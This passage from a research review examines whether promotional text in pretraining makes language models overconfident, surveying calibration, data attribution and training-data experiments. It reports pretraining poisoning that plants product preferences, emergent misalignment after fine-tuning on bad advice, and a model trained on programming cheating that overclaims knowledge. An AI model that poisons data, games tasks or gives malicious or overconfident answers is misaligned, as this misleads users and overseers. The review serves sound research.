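The DCLM models had the same code as the FineWeb-Edu models, but the smaller pretrained one had an alignment of 0.54 on language inference, so the change of code is unlikely to explain the fall to −0.12. Removing promotional text doesn't explain it well either. Wettig and colleagues found that the DCLM filter left even less openly promotional text than the FineWeb-Edu filter did. If removing that text had caused the fall, alignment should have fallen at least as much in the DCLM models.

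This comparison is still imperfect, because a filter also selects for a particular style. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that the DCLM classifier learned to score highly both chatbot-style answers and text resembling a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Training on DCLM therefore gives a model more explanatory writing as well as less sales copy, and confident explanations could separately affect calibration.

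Varying the proportions of web text and code changed the amount of promotional text about as much as the filters did. If the counts by Wettig and colleagues roughly apply to RefinedWeb, promotional formats made up 12% of the web-heavy RefinedWeb mixture (65% of 18.8%) and 5% of the code-heavy one. Replacing RefinedWeb with FineWeb-Edu in the web-heavy mixture would have reduced them to 6%. But adding code doesn't change the balance between promoters and careful writers on the same topic.

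None of the 20 benchmarks focuses on betting, investing or self-help, so they could detect an effect of tout text only if the effect had spread to subjects touts don't usually write about.

### Why pretrained models are often calibrated

Other research gives a reason to expect pretraining to produce good internal calibration, even when the corpus contains advertising. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied what they call semantic calibration. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped the answers that meant the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group matched the correct answer.

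More than 650 evaluations tested models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence. Larger base models were no better calibrated than smaller ones. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident.

Their explanation is that pretraining tends to remove errors that are easy to correct. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on its favourite answer to a certain kind of question, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the average loss by the following amount:

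0.6 × log₂(0.6 ÷ 0.7) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.3) = 0.033 bits per question

If the model can easily learn this adjustment, training should already have made it. But the model must predict roughly how it will answer before it writes the first word, which is realistic for a question about a capital city and much harder for a long calculation. As the explanation predicts, base models became miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step, though they were underconfident rather than overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would improve it. They have only partial proofs for the rest of the argument.

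These results are evidence against the idea that ordinary web text, including sales pages, makes models internally overconfident on every subject. They are much weaker evidence about betting tips. The theory applies to questions that resemble the training data, and it compares the model's answers with the answers in that data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions.

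Suppose Northfield and Ashdown are evenly matched, but Northfield has more fans, so 80% of match previews pick it. A model that predicts the previews perfectly will give Northfield an 80% probability of winning. It is calibrated to the previews but 30 points overconfident about the match. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that calibration on the next token entails nothing about whether a statement is true. On trivia, a model calibrated to the text is usually also calibrated to the truth, because most pages give the right answer.

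Nakkiran and colleagues also discuss training data that mixes several sources. A model can be calibrated on each source if it can predict its own answers and tell which source a question resembles. Otherwise it may be calibrated only on average. For example, it could give 70% confidence both to trivia answers that are right 90% of the time and to football predictions that are right 50% of the time. With equal numbers of each, its average confidence would match its overall accuracy, but it would be 20 points overconfident about football.

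They didn't study stated confidence, which can behave differently. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every combination of model and task. Larger models were better calibrated only because their accuracy rose towards that fixed level. The paper also reports how much each model's confidence would have to be softened to match its accuracy, on a scale where 1 means no change. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was 0.97 on school science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common myths. These models seem to have been about as confident in myths as in science, but wrong more often about the myths.

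### Calibration when the corpus stays the same

Calibration can differ considerably between models trained on the same text. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile corpus in the same order. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, every model scored only slightly better than chance, but the expected calibration error (ECE) fell steadily as the models got larger. The larger models gave lower probabilities to their guesses.

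Zhu and colleagues also followed a 1.4-billion-parameter model through pretraining. When it predicted the next token of ordinary text, its ECE soon settled at a low level while its accuracy kept rising. On MMLU, its accuracy barely improved, but its ECE kept falling until the last checkpoint, where it rose. Since none of these changes came from a different corpus, a fair comparison of corpora has to use models of the same size with the same amount of training.

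Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend with size, probably because they measured agreement among sampled answers rather than the probabilities of multiple-choice letters. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) examined longer text, comparing how uncertain base models were at each step of writing with how badly they predicted real text. The gap shrank very slowly as models got larger, and the study's estimates suggest that cutting it to a tenth could take ten billion times as much data. Three of the study's four model families don't have public training details, and the paper calls for experiments with controlled data mixtures to separate the effects of size and data.

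Another problem with comparing similar models is that confidence scores copied from one model can work almost as well for another. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with checkpoints of the open models Olmo 3 and Marin. It took an early checkpoint's confidence in its own answers to trivia questions and reused it as the confidence of later checkpoints. The copied confidence separated the later checkpoints' right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, only slightly below the 0.88 to 0.90 for confidence based on the later checkpoints' own answers. Copied confidence scores well because easy questions tend to stay easy, even though it contains no information about what the later model has learned.

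Wang and colleagues therefore separately examined questions that one checkpoint got right and another got wrong. On these questions, the copied confidence had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, no better than chance, compared with 0.73 to 0.82 for the later checkpoints' own confidence. The same method would suit a comparison between corpora. If two models differ only in whether they trained on promotional text, most of their answers will probably match, and a score over the whole test could hide a difference in the rest.

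### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to vary the amount of promotional text in pretraining and then measure calibration. Fan and colleagues measured confidence but didn't isolate promotional text.

Researchers could look for a relationship between promotional text and calibration without pretraining new models. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters on 25 corpora, including differently filtered versions of RefinedWeb, DCLM and FineWeb, and compared the corpora by how well the models did on ten tasks. Researchers could use the project's more than 30,000 checkpoints to measure the calibration of models trained on each corpus, then compare it with the corpus's share of promotional text. The corpora differ in many other ways, so a correlation wouldn't prove that promotional text was the cause, but the comparison would show whether a controlled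 experiment was worth running.

A controlled experiment would need about 800 questions per model on betting, investing and similar subjects to detect a five-point difference in overconfidence. This assumes that each model is right about half the time, which would give the difference a standard error of about 2.5 points. Researchers would also have to train each version several times, since two models trained on the same data can differ by chance.

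*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) takes less compute because it runs many experiments on training data within a single pretraining run. The study tested whether the changes interfered with one another. For example, increasing the number of tokens in a data-poisoning experiment significantly changed only that experiment's results. Researchers could add touts' previews of some invented teams and analysts' previews of others, then ask the finished model about both to see whether it copies each group's confidence about the teams that group covered. Measuring how much promotional text raises confidence on other subjects would require a second model trained without that text.

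## Tracing stated confidence back to training documents

Researchers can also use data attribution, which starts from a trained model and estimates which training documents led it to a particular answer. If tipsters' promotional text teaches models to overclaim, tipsters' match previews should be among the most influential documents behind a confident match prediction.

The ideal method is to retrain the model without one document and compare how well the two versions predict the answer:

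effect of document = loss on answer without document − loss on answer with document

A document has a positive effect if including it in pretraining made the answer more likely. Measuring this directly means retraining the model without that document, so a corpus of three billion documents would take three billion extra pretraining runs. Chance differences between runs would also make the results noisy. And if a thousand tipsters wrote nearly the same thing, removing any one of their pages might not change the answer, even if removing all of them would.

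Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. They use gradients, which measure how quickly the loss on a piece of text changes as each of the model's parameters changes:

influence of document = g(answer) · H⁻¹ g(document)

Here g is a gradient, with one number per parameter, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves. Where the curvature is high, even a small change to a parameter makes the model noticeably worse at predicting the rest of the corpus, so one document can't move that parameter far. Multiplying by H⁻¹ gives these parameters less weight.

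With billions of parameters, H is far too large to compute. The cheapest approximation ignores it and takes the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

similarity = g(answer) · g(document) ÷ (length of g(answer) × length of g(document))

A training step on a document moves the parameters against its loss gradient. If the answer's loss gradient points in a similar direction, the step also makes the answer more likely. Dividing the dot product of the two gradients by their lengths stops documents with very large gradients from dominating the ranking.

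Suppose a model has two parameters, and its gradient for a confident prediction of a Northfield win is (3, 4). The training loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, so H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| Document | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match preview | (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 | 15 |
| Long product page | (12, 0) | 36 | 0.60 | 9 |
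| Betting newsletter | (−4, 3) | 0 | 0.00 | 9 |

For the newsletter, the influence is 3 × (−4) ÷ 4 + 4 × 3 ÷ 1 = 9. The product page has the highest dot product only because its gradient is so long, and using the cosine corrects for that. But the newsletter's cosine is zero, even though its influence under the full formula equals the product page's.

The full formula has weaknesses too, since it assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with language models. To test the approximations, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models on a corpus with and without the sentences containing a certain grammatical construction or fact. They picked test items that only the model with the full corpus got right, then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences came from the removed group. In the model trained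 on the most text, the best figures ranged from 30% for reflexives like "the boy hurt himself" to 86% for sentences like "there are few cars". For facts, no method got above 35%. Gradient similarity without a curvature correction was consistently the weakest of the three approximations they tested.

### Influential documents often don't state the fact

A document can influence a model's answer without stating that answer. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million web passages and gave it 5,415 factual prompts. For each prompt, they ranked every passage with several methods. One was BM25, a standard keyword search that scores passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Another was their own method, TrackStar, which compares gradients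 after an approximate curvature correction.

They then had a separate model judge whether any of the ten top-ranked passages stated the fact. They also gave the trained model one more training step on each passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

| Ranking method | Facts stated in the top ten (%) | Average rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search | 84.5 | 0.83 |
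| Text embeddings | 82.6 | 0.54 |
| Gradient cosine, simpler correction | 39.3 | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 51.5 | 2.11 |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more than twice the effect on the model's predictions. For example, TrackStar's top passage for the home country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra was a list of credits for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Many influential passages mentioned only one of the two names in a fact, and may have taught the model which answers are common for that type of question.

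The training-step test favours gradient methods, because they calculate roughly the effect of a single small step. It also measures the effect of adding a passage at the end of training, which may differ from the effect of removing it at the start. As models grew and trained for longer, the passages that influenced an answer were more often the ones that stated the fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that other benchmarks give conflicting results on whether keyword search or gradient methods work better.

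Even so, the result matters for overclaiming. If the style of betting tipsters spreads to other subjects, a betting page could make a model's chemistry answers more assertive, and a keyword search for the chemistry question would miss that page.

### How TracVC works

The most direct attempt to trace confidence to training data is a method called TracVC. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, asked whether a model's stated confidence depends more on documents about the subject of the question or on documents that merely talk about confidence. The procedure has five steps:

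1. The model answers a question in as few words as possible.
2. A second prompt asks for the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that the answer is correct.
3. BM25 finds the ten training documents closest to the question and answer (the content documents) and the ten closest to the second prompt and the stated probability (the confidence documents).
4. Each document gets a score, which is the cosine similarity between its gradient and the gradient for the whole exchange.
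5. Every content document is compared with every confidence document, which makes 100 pairs per question, and the one with the higher score wins.

The result for a model is a ratio over all the questions:

ratio = pairs won by content documents ÷ pairs won by confidence documents

A ratio above 1 means that content documents won more often. Xia and colleagues used 4,817 questions from TruthfulQA and four sets on general knowledge and science. They tested four models at different stages of post-training, for a total of eleven. Three of the four belong to the OLMo family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its training data. The fourth is a version of Llama 3.1, for which only the post-training data are public.

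The table shows the ratios for the finished OLMo models, with separate searches of pretraining and post-training data.

| Model | Ratio, pretraining data | Pairs won by content documents | Ratio, post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 43% | 0.80 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 53% | 1.72 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 53% | 1.22 |

The pretraining ratios are all fairly close to 1, which would mean an even balance. OLMo2-13B's ratio was between 0.71 and 0.84 on each of the five question sets, so its below-1 result isn't due to one unusual set.

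Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. They also found that the later stages of post-training changed the ratio but generally didn't move it across 1, and they suggest that pretraining may determine whether it is above or below 1. This is hard to test with these models because the earliest version of each had already been fine-tuned on example answers, and the comparison used only documents from post-training. A base model's ratio on the same documents would show whether fine-tuning had moved it across 1.

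### Do the ratios show that models learn to sound confident?

The finding that a larger model relies more on confidence wording rests on OLMo2-13B alone. The natural comparison is OLMo2-7B, but the two differ in more than size. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) report in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* that the 13B model was pretrained on 5 trillion tokens and the 7B model on 3.9 trillion, and that the 13B model's peak learning rate was three times as high. The size effect could be tested further on the 32-billion-parameter model in the same family.

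The result also depends on how the scores are summarised. OLMo-7B's ratio favours content, but when Xia and colleagues looked only at the most influential document for each question, more than half were confidence documents from pretraining. OLMo2-13B's ratio favours confidence wording, but its average score was higher for content documents. Xia and colleagues prefer the ratio because a few extreme scores can't dominate it. That is reasonable, but a strong preference for one kind of document should show up in all three summaries.

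A low ratio wouldn't prove that a model overclaims, either. Any model that replies with a number between 0 and 1 has to learn what such a reply looks like, and documents about probability are a sensible place to learn it. A perfectly calibrated model could have a ratio of 0.75. The ratio didn't correlate significantly with accuracy across question sets. OLMo2-13B had higher ratios on questions it answered correctly, which fits the idea that it draws on relevant documents when it has seen them, but the smaller models didn't show this pattern.

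The score may also have little to do with the stated probability. The gradient covers the question, the answer, the confidence prompt and the probability. When Xia and colleagues left out the probability, the pretraining ratios hardly changed: from 0.75 to 0.74 for OLMo2-13B, from 1.12 to 1.15 for OLMo2-7B, and not at all for OLMo-7B. They interpret this as robustness, but it also means that the ratio can't explain why a model wrote 0.9 instead of 0.6, which a theory of overconfidence has to explain.

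The confidence documents probably vary much less than the questions do. The second prompt is always the same, so the search changes only when the stated probability does. If a model used ten different probabilities, all 4,817 questions would share at most 100 confidence documents from pretraining. A few odd documents among them could shift the ratio for the whole model.

The main limitation for the question about promotional text is that the search matches words in the prompt, such as "probability", "answer" and "correct". BM25 will therefore favour pages like statistics exercises and quiz instructions. A tipster's claim such as "Northfield win this one, guaranteed" contains none of those words. If someone asks about the match, the tipster's page is more likely to be retrieved as a content document, and TracVC would then count its influence as evidence that the model's confidence was based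 on relevant content.

The similarity score favours shared words as well. Xia and colleagues calculated gradients only for the input embeddings, a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. In a model with separate input and output tables, such as OLMo-7B, a text produces gradients only in the rows for tokens it contains. The rest of the network affects the size and direction of those gradients, but two texts can match only through tokens they share. The row for "guaranteed" in a tipster's page therefore adds nothing to the match unless the exchange also contains that word. Chang and colleagues instead left the token embeddings out of their gradients.

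Xia and colleagues acknowledge that scores like theirs can be poor predictors of the effects of retraining, so they interpret only totals over many questions. Adding up many scores reduces random error but doesn't remove a consistent bias towards shared words. The researchers didn't retrain any model without the highest-scoring documents.

### Which corpus the models learned from

Xia and colleagues searched an existing index of Dolma v1.7, a public Ai2 corpus, which they list as the pretraining data for all three OLMo models. Ai2's records don't support that listing for any of the three.

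The mismatch is smallest for OLMo-7B. According to the version history in Ai2's *Dolma* (2023), OLMo-7B trained on a sample of about 1.9 trillion tokens from v1.5, while v1.7 was for a later model, OLMo-7B-v1.7. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes a sample of about 2 trillion tokens. The two versions overlap considerably, since about 64% of the tokens in v1.7 come from sources that earlier versions also used. But Ai2 refiltered the web text for v1.7 and added new sources. One of these is Flan, a collection of instructions with answers, where a search for the confidence prompt's wording could easily find matches.

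The OLMo 2 models were trained mostly on a different corpus, DCLM. Walsh and colleagues report that it supplied 3.71 trillion of the 3.90 trillion tokens (95%) in their main pretraining mix. Dolma v1.7 supplied only research papers, mathematics and encyclopaedia text, which made up less than 3% of the mix. Some web pages are probably in both corpora because both draw on Common Crawl. But the DCLM filter removes most overt advertising, so a sales page found in Dolma may well be missing from OLMo 2's training data.

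TracVC works even on documents the model never trained on, because it needs only the text and the model to calculate a gradient. For the OLMo 2 models, the pretraining ratios therefore mostly describe which documents resemble the exchange, and can't show which ones shaped the model. The post-training ratios avoid this problem because Xia and colleagues built their own index of each model's post-training data. OLMo2-13B's post-training ratio was still below 1, at 0.80, which supports their conclusion about that model better than its pretraining ratio of 0.75 does. However, the 0.80 is evidence about post-training data rather than web text.

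### What an attribution study of tout text would need

No published study seems to have sorted influential documents by register or commercial intent and related those categories to a model's confidence. The closest work on persuasive text concerns animal welfare. *Small edits, large models* (2026) found that 125 Wikipedia edits by a small group of volunteers measurably changed a model's behaviour on the topics they had edited. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) varied the style of training text and found that evaluative and moralising versions of a scenario shifted a model more than concrete descriptions of it, which suggests that how a text makes its case can matter as well as its subject. But this second study compared models' behaviour after training and didn't attribute their answers to individual documents, and neither study was about degrees of confidence.

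A simple first step would be to search a model's training data for the phrases it uses to express certainty. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds and displays training documents that match parts of a model's output word for word. If a model writes that gold is "sure to outperform inflation", researchers could see whether the phrase appears in sales pages, news or textbooks. A match wouldn't show that the page caused the model to write the phrase, and the tool would miss pages from which the model learned the same tone in different words.

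Sindlinger and colleagues studied grammar by scoring each training sentence against a correct and an incorrect version of the same test sentence, then ranking the training sentences by the difference between the two scores. Researchers could adapt this method to estimate influence on tone. For tout text, the two versions would make the same prediction with different degrees of confidence, such as "Northfield will win, guaranteed" and "Northfield are slight favourites". The invented scores below show why the difference matters.

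| Training document | Similarity to boosted version | Similarity to hedged version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's preview | 0.35 | 0.38 | −0.03 |
| Tipster's preview | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

The analyst's preview ranks first by similarity to the boosted version alone, because it has more in common with the subject, but the tipster's preview ranks first by the difference. In the grammar experiments, using the difference was essential for two of the four constructions and changed little for the other two.

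Researchers would also need to label the documents, and could use the categories of Wettig and colleagues and the commercial-bias scale of Idahl and colleagues. They would then have to compare the most influential documents with ordinary documents on the same topic. Finding that 40% of the most influential betting pages were heavily promotional would be little evidence that promotional text had more influence if 40% of all betting pages in the corpus were heavily promotional too.

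A difference would still only be a reason to suspect sales talk. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn that a readable label for a group of influential documents is only a hypothesis, since shared words, layout or source website could produce the same scores. They argue that researchers must change the training data to find out whether the documents matter. They also propose a test that would label part of a corpus with the topics and formats from Wettig and colleagues, though its purpose is to choose better training data in general.

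Removing influential documents from training data can change a model's behaviour less than expected. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues (2025) ranked a small model's training documents by their influence on toxic output. Dropping the top 10% reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Many documents scored highly because of common function words or a single unusual token. When the researchers instead penalised the model for learning roughly 2% of the tokens, chosen for their influence on toxic output in particular, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. Promotional text might also need to be handled by token rather than by document, because an otherwise sensible match preview can contain one sentence that guarantees a win.

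An experiment on this scale would need only modest computing power. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that repeating all their reported experiments would take about 730 hours on a single graphics processor. Their models were too small to give useful confidence ratings, but researchers could measure how much probability a small model assigns to the boosted and hedged versions of each prediction. They would train one model on all the data, a second with the tout pages that attribution ranked highest removed, and a third with the same number of randomly chosen pages on the same topics removed.

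If the model without the tout pages used boosters at least as much as the third model, either the high scores would have been misleading or the model would have learned the same habit from other pages. The second explanation is plausible because when Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that supported particular facts, accuracy on those facts fell by less than four percentage points. Boosters are surely harder to remove from a corpus than facts, since people also use them in news, reviews and forum posts.

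## Adding clickbait, product claims and reckless advice to training

Several groups have added product claims, clickbait or reckless advice at different stages of training and compared the resulting models with controls. None of them both added promotional text to pretraining and measured calibration.

### Product preferences planted in pretraining

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models on text that always favoured one product over its competitor, such as HP printers over Epson printers. They used 50 pairs of products and chose the favourite in each pair at random, so the planted preference didn't depend on popular opinion. The models had between 604 million and 7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted text. The controls were models of the same sizes trained without the planted text.

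The researchers then fine-tuned the models on example answers and applied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. They asked each model new questions about the same products and compared the probabilities of an answer naming the planted favourite and one naming the competitor. The models trained on planted text gave the favourite the higher probability more often than the controls did, and this bias remained after both stages of post-training.

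Unsupported product claims in pretraining can therefore influence a finished assistant. But Zhang and colleagues measured which answer was more likely, not how confident the model was. A pair counted as a success whether the promoted answer was slightly or much more probable. Many of the questions, such as which brand is more reliable, also have no agreed answer, so researchers couldn't compare the model's confidence with its accuracy.

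The planted text was also more concentrated than 0.1% suggests. It amounted to 100 million tokens, or at least a million for each pair of products, and every planted answer named the same winner. Tipsters don't agree like this about who will win a match, but most of them sound certain, so their certainty would be repeated consistently in training data.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding more synthetic documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, while adding more about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The same design could test the effect of tipsters' and analysts' previews, but this study measured behaviour, so its results don't show whether a model would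 also copy how confident its training text sounds.

### Clickbait in continued pretraining

Continued pretraining trains a finished model to predict more text. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, did this to four small models with posts from Twitter (now X), using two definitions of junk. The first definition covered posts of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, and the control text was posts of more than 100 tokens with none of these. The second was based on content. GPT-4o mini labelled posts junk if they had superficial topics, such as conspiracy theories and exaggerated claims, or an attention-seeking style, such as clickbait and capitalised phrases like "TODAY ONLY". Its labels agreed with those of three graduate students 76% of the time.

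The second definition is much closer to promotional text, though it doesn't require a post to sell anything. For the first definition, the junk and control sets each had about 1.2 million tokens. After this training, every model received the same short instruction fine-tuning.

The researchers varied the share of junk for one of the models, Llama 3 8B Instruct. In the table, the reasoning score is the percentage of difficult science questions the model got right when told to reason step by step. The personality scores, also out of 100, come from a multiple-choice test about what to do in everyday situations.

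| Share of junk | Popular posts: reasoning | Popular: narcissism | Popular: psychopathy | Sensational posts: reasoning | Sensational: narcissism | Sensational: psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added posts | 77.2 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 77.2 | 33.5 | 2.2 |
| 0% (control posts only) | 72.1 | 21.9 | 39.7 | 76.6 | 24.2 | 25.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 21.8 | 39.3 | 77.6 | 23.7 | 27.3 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 24.0 | 29.4 | 77.3 | 16.9 | 23.5 |
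| 80% | 64.1 | 28.3 | 74.1 | 77.6 | 17.4 | 9.3 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 47.0 | 75.7 | 67.7 | 20.9 | 46.1 |

The model's reasoning got steadily worse as the share of popular posts rose. Sensational posts, the kind of junk that most resembles sales talk, had no visible effect on reasoning until they made up the whole data set. With 80% sensational posts and 20% better ones, the model reasoned as well as it did with no junk.

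The personality scores are harder to interpret because training on the control posts alone raised psychopathy from 2.2 to 25.8 or 39.7, while the score after training on a mixture with 80% sensational posts was 9.3. Narcissism, the trait closest to boasting, was slightly lower after training on sensational posts than on control posts. These results don't support the idea that exaggerated text makes a model more self-important.

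Popular posts were also shorter than their controls. When Xing and colleagues separated the two factors, popularity alone lowered reasoning scores by 16.6 points and shortness alone by 10.0. In most of the new mistakes, the model answered without reasoning. Such a model might be more overconfident if it sounded just as sure while being wrong more often, but this is a guess because the researchers didn't measure stated confidence, hedging or calibration.

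Further training recovered only part of the lost performance. The researchers fine-tuned the model trained on popular posts with up to 50,000 instructions, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the posts. They also tried continued pretraining on up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text. After the most effective treatment, the reasoning score was still 17.3 points below the original model's, compared with 20 points before. The gap in understanding long texts shrank from about 23 points to 9. But training on the control posts also lowered the reasoning score by 5 points, so part of the remaining reasoning gap came from training on tweets in general.

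A later study, *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026), reused the Brain Rot set-up to test whether attribution methods could find 5,000 good samples mixed with 45,000 junk ones. Of the samples its own method selected, 87.6% were good. This suggests that developers could remove such junk from a small pool, but the study doesn't independently confirm the original findings.

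### Reckless advice in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and the model began to give malicious answers to ordinary questions. Turner and colleagues (2025) then produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

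Risky financial advice is the closest of these to tout text. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a data set of 6,000 examples whose answers recommend putting emergency savings into volatile assets, borrowing to speculate, or concentrating savings in one risky opportunity, much as a trading guru might. But the people who build such data sets choose advice because it is bad, whereas a tipster's pick in an even match is right about half the time.

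*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The model's score on MASK, a test of honesty, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The drop in honesty is more relevant to overclaiming than the rise in misaligned answers, but a model can also overclaim honestly, by stating a belief that it holds far too confidently.

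Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a broader set of subjects. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, personal finance, career development and car maintenance. For each question it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set and asked each copy 44 questions meant to bring out misaligned behaviour.

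Models trained on wrong answers in any area became misaligned, while those trained on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

This is strong evidence that bad text on one subject can influence answers on another. The imitation argument depends on this influence to explain how tout text could affect more than betting and investing. However, Wang and colleagues defined misalignment as malice or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, so a model that began to guarantee a Northfield win would have scored zero.

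They did measure something closer to overclaiming in a side experiment, though with different training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating at programming tasks, then asked it questions it couldn't answer without tools it didn't have. It gave confident answers more often than a control model did, and it also more often answered questions about events after its training data ended. Training on such examples can therefore make a model claim knowledge it lacks, even when its misalignment score stays at zero.

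### Internal features and the text that activates them

To find out why narrow training had such broad effects, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks a model's internal activations into a large number of features, each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. They trained it on activations from the base model of GPT-4o as it processed pretraining text. Their search had four steps:

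1. Measure how strongly each of 2.1 million features is active before and after fine-tuning on bad advice.
2. Keep the 1,000 or so features whose activity increased most.
3. Strengthen each one artificially in the original model to see whether it causes misalignment, and weaken it in the misaligned models to see whether it reduces misalignment.
4. Look up the web pages and chats on which the most effective features are most active.

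Of the ten features with the strongest effects, the one called "toxic persona" was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Another was most active on long passages in which the writer sarcastically recommends reckless schemes. A feature linked to understatement, such as describing something serious as harmless, was particularly active in models trained on subtly wrong advice.

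None of the ten features corresponds to a salesperson or a tipster. GPT-4o may still have such a feature, because the search kept only features that caused malicious answers. The search could have dropped a feature for sales patter at the third step even if that feature had become more active. Researchers could look for one by repeating the search and selecting features that change the number of boosters and hedges.

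In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, a study of four open models, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a feature more directly connected to hedging. They fine-tuned models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. In Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, this weakened a feature labelled "polite uncertainty markers". When they strengthened it again, the share of misaligned answers from the model trained on medical advice fell from 27.5% to 1.25%.

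That is the best sign in this group of experiments that training on bad advice could reduce hedging. But the label only briefly describes the text on which the feature is active, and it may be incomplete. Strengthening the feature could also have made the model more polite or more like an ordinary assistant. The researchers could have done a simple check by counting hedges in the model's answers, but they didn't.

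### Human-written pages have a weaker effect

Language models wrote nearly all of the data sets behind these results, whereas people wrote most web pages, and the difference seems to matter. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated the features linked to misalignment. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and a good deal of sarcastic or political opinion. Among pages with adult content, the urgent calls to action typical of advertisements also activated some features strongly.

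The researchers then fine-tuned models on two versions of the best matches. In the first, GPT-4o mini tidied each page but kept its content and tone. In the second, it used the page only as inspiration for a new question and answer. Models trained on the tidied pages gave at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and in that case 32% of all answers were incoherent. With the newly written answers, misalignment in Gemma 3 27B reached 10.4%, with 9.6% of answers incoherent. Training on answers inspired by randomly chosen pages produced only 4.0% misalignment, so the content of the pages mattered too.

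Wang and colleagues had also seen little effect from human writing when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on people's wrong answers to math problems and on insecure code from real projects. Misalignment stayed below 1% in models that remained coherent, and the toxic persona feature was barely active.

These results weaken the case for generalising from fine-tuning on bad advice to pretraining on tout text, since tout text is mostly written by people and rarely looks like an assistant answering a user. Vetter and colleagues suggest that synthetic answers may work by attaching an existing persona to the role of the assistant. If so, web pages could still have created the persona in pretraining, even though training on them later does little to bring it out. Testing this would require adding or removing such pages during pretraining, which Vetter and colleagues couldn't afford.

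### Overconfidence from false answers

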